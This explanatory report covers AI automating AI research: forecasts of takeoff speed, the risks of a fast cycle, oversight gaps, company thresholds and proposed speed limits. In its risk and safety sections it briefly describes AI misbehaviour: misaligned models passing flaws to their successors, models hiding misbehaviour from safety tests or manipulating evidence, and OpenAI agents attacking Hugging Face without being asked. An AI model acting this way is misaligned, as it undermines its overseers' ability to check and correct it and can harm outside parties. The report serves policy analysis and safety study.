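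In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu prefer to forecast the full automation of remote work by asking how many major abilities AI still lacks and how long such abilities have taken to develop in the past. They reject simply extending the fast trends in AI, and they also reject extrapolating from the very small share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which would put full automation centuries away. Their method suggests that a sudden takeoff is less likely if many abilities are missing and each needs its own breakthrough. It would be a poor guide if automated research could make several of those breakthroughs at once.

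### What surveys show

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers considered the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half gave it at least an even chance of being broadly correct. The survey predates most of the evidence about AI agents, and researchers who find the argument plausible may still not expect the speedup to happen.

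METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for the probability that effective compute would start growing three times as fast. Even if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median was only 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought that post-training improvements were the most likely to accelerate and that the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They wouldn't have changed their forecasts much if AI beat people at day-long tasks, because many already expected this by 2027.

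These forecasts look cautious beside METR's later estimate for Anthropic, though the two measure different things. The survey was also a small pilot, and its participants answered more than a year before that estimate came out. A new survey would be a better way than either to find out what researchers think now.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from different beliefs about whether ability has thresholds, how much effort has already gone into AI research, how large a lead one company can get, and how much the outside world can slow the rise.

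Research can speed up suddenly even if AI's abilities improve smoothly. Under Amdahl's law, if AI is already far faster than people, taking over the last 1% of the work from them can make research many times faster. Christiano's slightly worse AI would still come first, but the final small improvement would have a much larger effect than the ones before it. The size of that effect depends on whether AI takes over the last tasks one by one or all at about the same time, and on how long experiments take.

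Large jumps are more likely where people have overlooked something valuable. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements on a thousand processors. If it took over or rented 10,000 times as much computing power and this made it only ten times as fast, the work would take five years, and each improvement would then run on far more hardware. Such an increase in computing power was easier to imagine when AI research was small. A company that already has 1% of the world's AI chips can get at most 100 times as many, even by acquiring all the rest. Heavy investment has made a sudden gain from idle hardware less likely, which supports Christiano's view.

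Researchers may have overlooked useful algorithms despite heavy investment. Progress can also look sudden even when people found the improvements gradually. This would be true of OpenAI if the rapid fall in its pretraining loss came from applying a backlog of unused improvements.

How far one company gets ahead depends on its speed as well as its head start. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each becomes ten times as fast when it automates its research. In the three months before the second company automates, the first makes as much progress as it used to make in 30. The second is still three months behind, but the gap in ability has grown tenfold. Even a gradual acceleration across the whole industry could give one company a large temporary advantage.

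Hanson listed several things that would narrow such a gap, including information leaks, shared standards and dependence on the same suppliers. A design that depends on a few crucial choices would instead help the leader. AI companies hire from one another and buy similar chips, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. But competitors could learn less from a company's best models if it kept them for internal use. METR's figure is also lower when it includes other companies' models, which suggests that Anthropic has recently sped up more than the field as a whole.

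The outside world can slow AI's spread through the economy without slowing AI research. Hospitals and regulators may take years to adopt a new model, while the company that made it uses it the same day. AI laboratories still depend on others for chips, electricity and, for some abilities, experience of real work. If they can make most of their progress without more of these, AI could improve very quickly while the economy hardly changes, much as Yudkowsky predicted. If they can't, the takeoff could go no faster than factories and customers allow, as Hanson expected. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year.

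## Why would a fast cycle be dangerous, and what is proposed?

A fast cycle could make advanced AI more dangerous by leaving people less time to prepare for new abilities, check new systems and stop any one group from getting too far ahead. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, set out these dangers in a September 2026 paper. They consider the dangers uncertain, but they want governments to prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

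### Defences that arrive too late

Even slow progress could produce AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that puts many people out of work. Faster AI research brings these problems forward, and defences may not keep pace because many of them depend on factories, hospitals and parliaments. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

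Suppose warning signs appear four years before AI can help design a dangerous new virus. A country needs three years to prepare: six months to design vaccines and tests, and 30 months to build factories and stockpiles. At the present pace, it is ready a year before the danger arrives. If AI research goes five times as fast, the danger arrives in less than ten months. Even if AI does all the design work instantly, building the factories and stockpiles still takes 30 months, so the country is ready about 20 months too late.

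Defenders may find it easier to keep up in computer security, because AI can look for software flaws and write fixes at similar speeds. But organisations still have to install the fixes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in its first weeks of use, and that fixing flaws fast enough had already become harder than finding them.

The order in which new abilities arrive also matters. A model could become skilled at biology before its developer can reliably prevent misuse. But any given weapon would be less dangerous if AI could already predict when and how attackers would strike. In their March 2026 paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress could push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce, though it could also get them to act sooner.

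### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

A misaligned AI has goals or habits that its developers didn't intend. When people write the code and read the results, they have many chances to notice these flaws. As AI takes over the work, they get fewer chances and less practice, and the company has to rely on AI to check AI. Chan and colleagues consider doing this reliably an unsolved problem. If the AI that prepares the training data or runs the tests is misaligned, it could pass the flaw on to the next model, which would then help build another. The company could end up with very capable AI that works against it and no staff who know how to find the cause. Chan and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, such a loss of control could lead to human extinction.

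Anthropic thinks the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. It also says models might be capable and well-intentioned enough to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop development if they can't. Both are forecasts, because nobody has watched AI build many generations of AI without people. But there is already some cause for concern. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and in 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

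Each new generation of AI is another chance for something to go wrong, and a fast cycle adds to the danger by leaving less time to check each model. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such flaw in 20 generations is then 33%, whether they take ten years or one. But over ten years, researchers have six months to study each model closely and improve their tests. Over one year, they have less than three weeks per model and might miss more flaws. If that raises the chance per model to 5%, the chance of at least one uncaught flaw in 20 generations rises to 64%.

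In their March paper, Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more code and experiments to review, and by making each decision matter more if the next model is a bigger step forward. It can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time they save on checking, though a company in a race may prefer them to spend it on the next model.

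### A lead that nobody can check

A fast cycle could make a lead of a few months equal to years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues worry about what a government or company could do with such an advantage. Courts, rivals and other countries can restrain a powerful group only if it can't vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. Rivals that expected this might attack first, so the danger could begin before anyone had a decisive lead.

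The same thing could happen within a country. People who seize power need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, who can refuse. If AI does those jobs, fewer people have to agree. A small group with secret access to the best AI could also use it to influence key decision-makers. Within AI companies, needing fewer human researchers could also leave decisions about dangerous systems to a handful of people.

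Competitors may catch up quickly enough to prevent this. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would amount to more than three years of progress at today's rate. Sharing powerful AI more widely would help limit the leader's power, but it would also give more people the means to misuse the technology.

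### Can safety research keep pace?

A fast cycle would also bring AI's benefits, including cures for diseases, perhaps years or decades sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Some benefits would still take time, because even a brilliant AI can't know the effects of taking a drug for decades until people have done so.

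AI can also speed up safety research. Teams of Claude agents did much better than two human researchers on one safety problem, although the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The danger of a fast cycle depends on whether safety research speeds up enough to keep pace with AI capabilities.

Suppose AI will become dangerously capable in 12 months at the present pace, and researchers need ten months to make it safe. If AI makes both capabilities research and safety research four times as fast, the safety work still finishes first, but by two weeks instead of two months. If capabilities research becomes four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the safety work takes five months and finishes two months after AI becomes dangerous. A three-month pause in capabilities research would then put safety a month ahead, provided that safety research continued at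 its faster pace.

AI will probably help less with safety than with other AI research, because it learns best from results that a computer can check, and safety is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues note that a model may hide its misbehaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a new safety method works or has only taught the model to hide better. If an AI agent claims to have made its successor trustworthy, no quick test can confirm the claim, and the people judging it may have to trust the agent too.

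For safety research to keep pace, companies would therefore have to give safety teams enough chips and staff as well as AI agents, find tests that a deceptive model can't easily pass, and hold back a new model when the safety work is late. They could also give safety research a larger share of their AI labour than it would get in an ordinary race, to make up for the smaller benefit it gets from each agent.

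Amodei thinks extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He saw little use for the pause people proposed then, because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers can now study these problems directly, and he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what companies do with the time. If they spent a pause inventing better algorithms to use as soon as it ended, progress could jump when training resumed.

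### What companies could report

Governments can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about. AI companies use their newest models internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify which figures companies must report.

Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The March paper by Chan and colleagues adds measures of oversight. The table lists the main requests from both.

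| What a company would report | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Whether software progress is speeding up |
| Spending on people, experiments and AI labour | How strong the feedback loop is |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces | How much research AI has really taken over |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still do research or mostly check it |
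| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and what AI has permission to do | How much control people have handed over |
| Errors that review missed, and attempts by AI to subvert the research | Whether oversight is working |
| Productivity gains of safety teams and other teams | Whether safety research is keeping pace |

No single figure would be enough. For example, a company might let AI make more of its important decisions because AI has become more reliable, but that explanation would be less convincing if the number of errors in AI's work also rose. Some figures would also be hard to define. When a person suggests an idea and AI does everything else, the company could credit the advance to either.

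Some of the data would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would inform the dispute over whether a shortage of chips can stop the loop. Companies have reasons to keep such figures secret, so the March paper proposes that governments collect them confidentially and publish industry-wide totals.

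Chan and colleagues also suggest putting independent inspectors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. Inspectors could check whether reported figures were true, and they might notice problems that nobody had thought to measure. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

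Some AI companies have specified in advance what level of AI research ability would require stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets a threshold that is reached if the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years' worth of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain.

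Anthropic has revised the wording since, but doubled progress is still the central test. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

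Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the April version of the policy, the company plans to improve its security, keep records of all critical AI development, search them for signs of trouble, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. Each developer should make a strong case that its AI has no dangerous goals, that no government could steal and misuse it, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it. The developer should also allow for the possibility that its AI has manipulated the evidence.

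Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It later clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

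In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with being honest about the change, but objects that the company has replaced hard limits with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Anthropic's point about competition is fair, but a limit is most useful when a company is under pressure to ignore it. Anthropic said it had reached this threshold less than nine months after dropping the commitment to pause.

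OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 took a firmer position on paper. Its highest threshold for self-improvement was either a superhuman AI research scientist or AI that made a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept this up for months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards, but it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon hadn't reached either of the company's two thresholds.

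These thresholds are hard to compare. If AI had tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's highest one. Each company also judges whether it has passed its own thresholds, using data that outsiders mostly can't see.

### Slowing down together

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. It expected that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree in advance on what would start it, what would end it and who would decide.

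They would also have to know that the others had stopped. Anthropic considers this much harder than checking an arms treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips with many other purposes. A company or country that secretly carried on could take the lead. Arms inspections show that rivals can sometimes check on each other, but building the necessary systems and trust took decades. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to fund research into verification now and to prepare ways of pausing particular kinds of work in data centres.

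Amodei has since moved from a conditional offer to some limited steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants laws that require testing, put evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of self-improvement. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he also wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety. Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

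The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

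A waiting period slows a fast cycle proportionally more than a slow one. If a new model takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle at most 16% longer. If AI could build one in ten days, the same wait would make the cycle up to 2.4 times as long, and a 60-day wait would make it up to seven times as long. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. The rule would also need a clear definition of a new model, or a company could keep retraining an old one and never have to wait. The rule would limit how often AI can improve, but each improvement could still be any size.

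The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would also address the size of the improvements by letting the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The government would have to choose a measure of capability. A limit based on one set of tests might leave companies free to improve abilities that the tests didn't cover, and a limit on training compute would miss gains from better algorithms. Timing is another problem, because most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

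### Objections to slowing down

A government that can slow AI research can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours, which would help create the concentration of power that the rule should prevent. They suggest telling the public more about the AI that governments use, and giving courts, legislatures and citizens their own AI tools. Clear legal tests for when a slowdown starts and ends would also make it harder for officials to favour particular companies.

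Delay can lead to deaths as well as lost money. If a new treatment would save 100,000 people a year, a six-month delay means 50,000 more deaths. This is a strong argument against a long halt to all AI work, but a weaker one against slowing self-improvement. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and a drug that needs years of trials might not arrive much later. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

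Some critics suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its share price rose about 8% on the morning it announced the waiting period and the training delay, so investors evidently didn't expect these steps to hurt the company much.

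Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. His objection is a better argument for outside regulation than for ignoring the warnings. Many people who share the concern have no AI products to sell, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. But the companies' financial interests are a good reason not to rely on their estimates of how fast AI is improving or their decisions about when to slow down.
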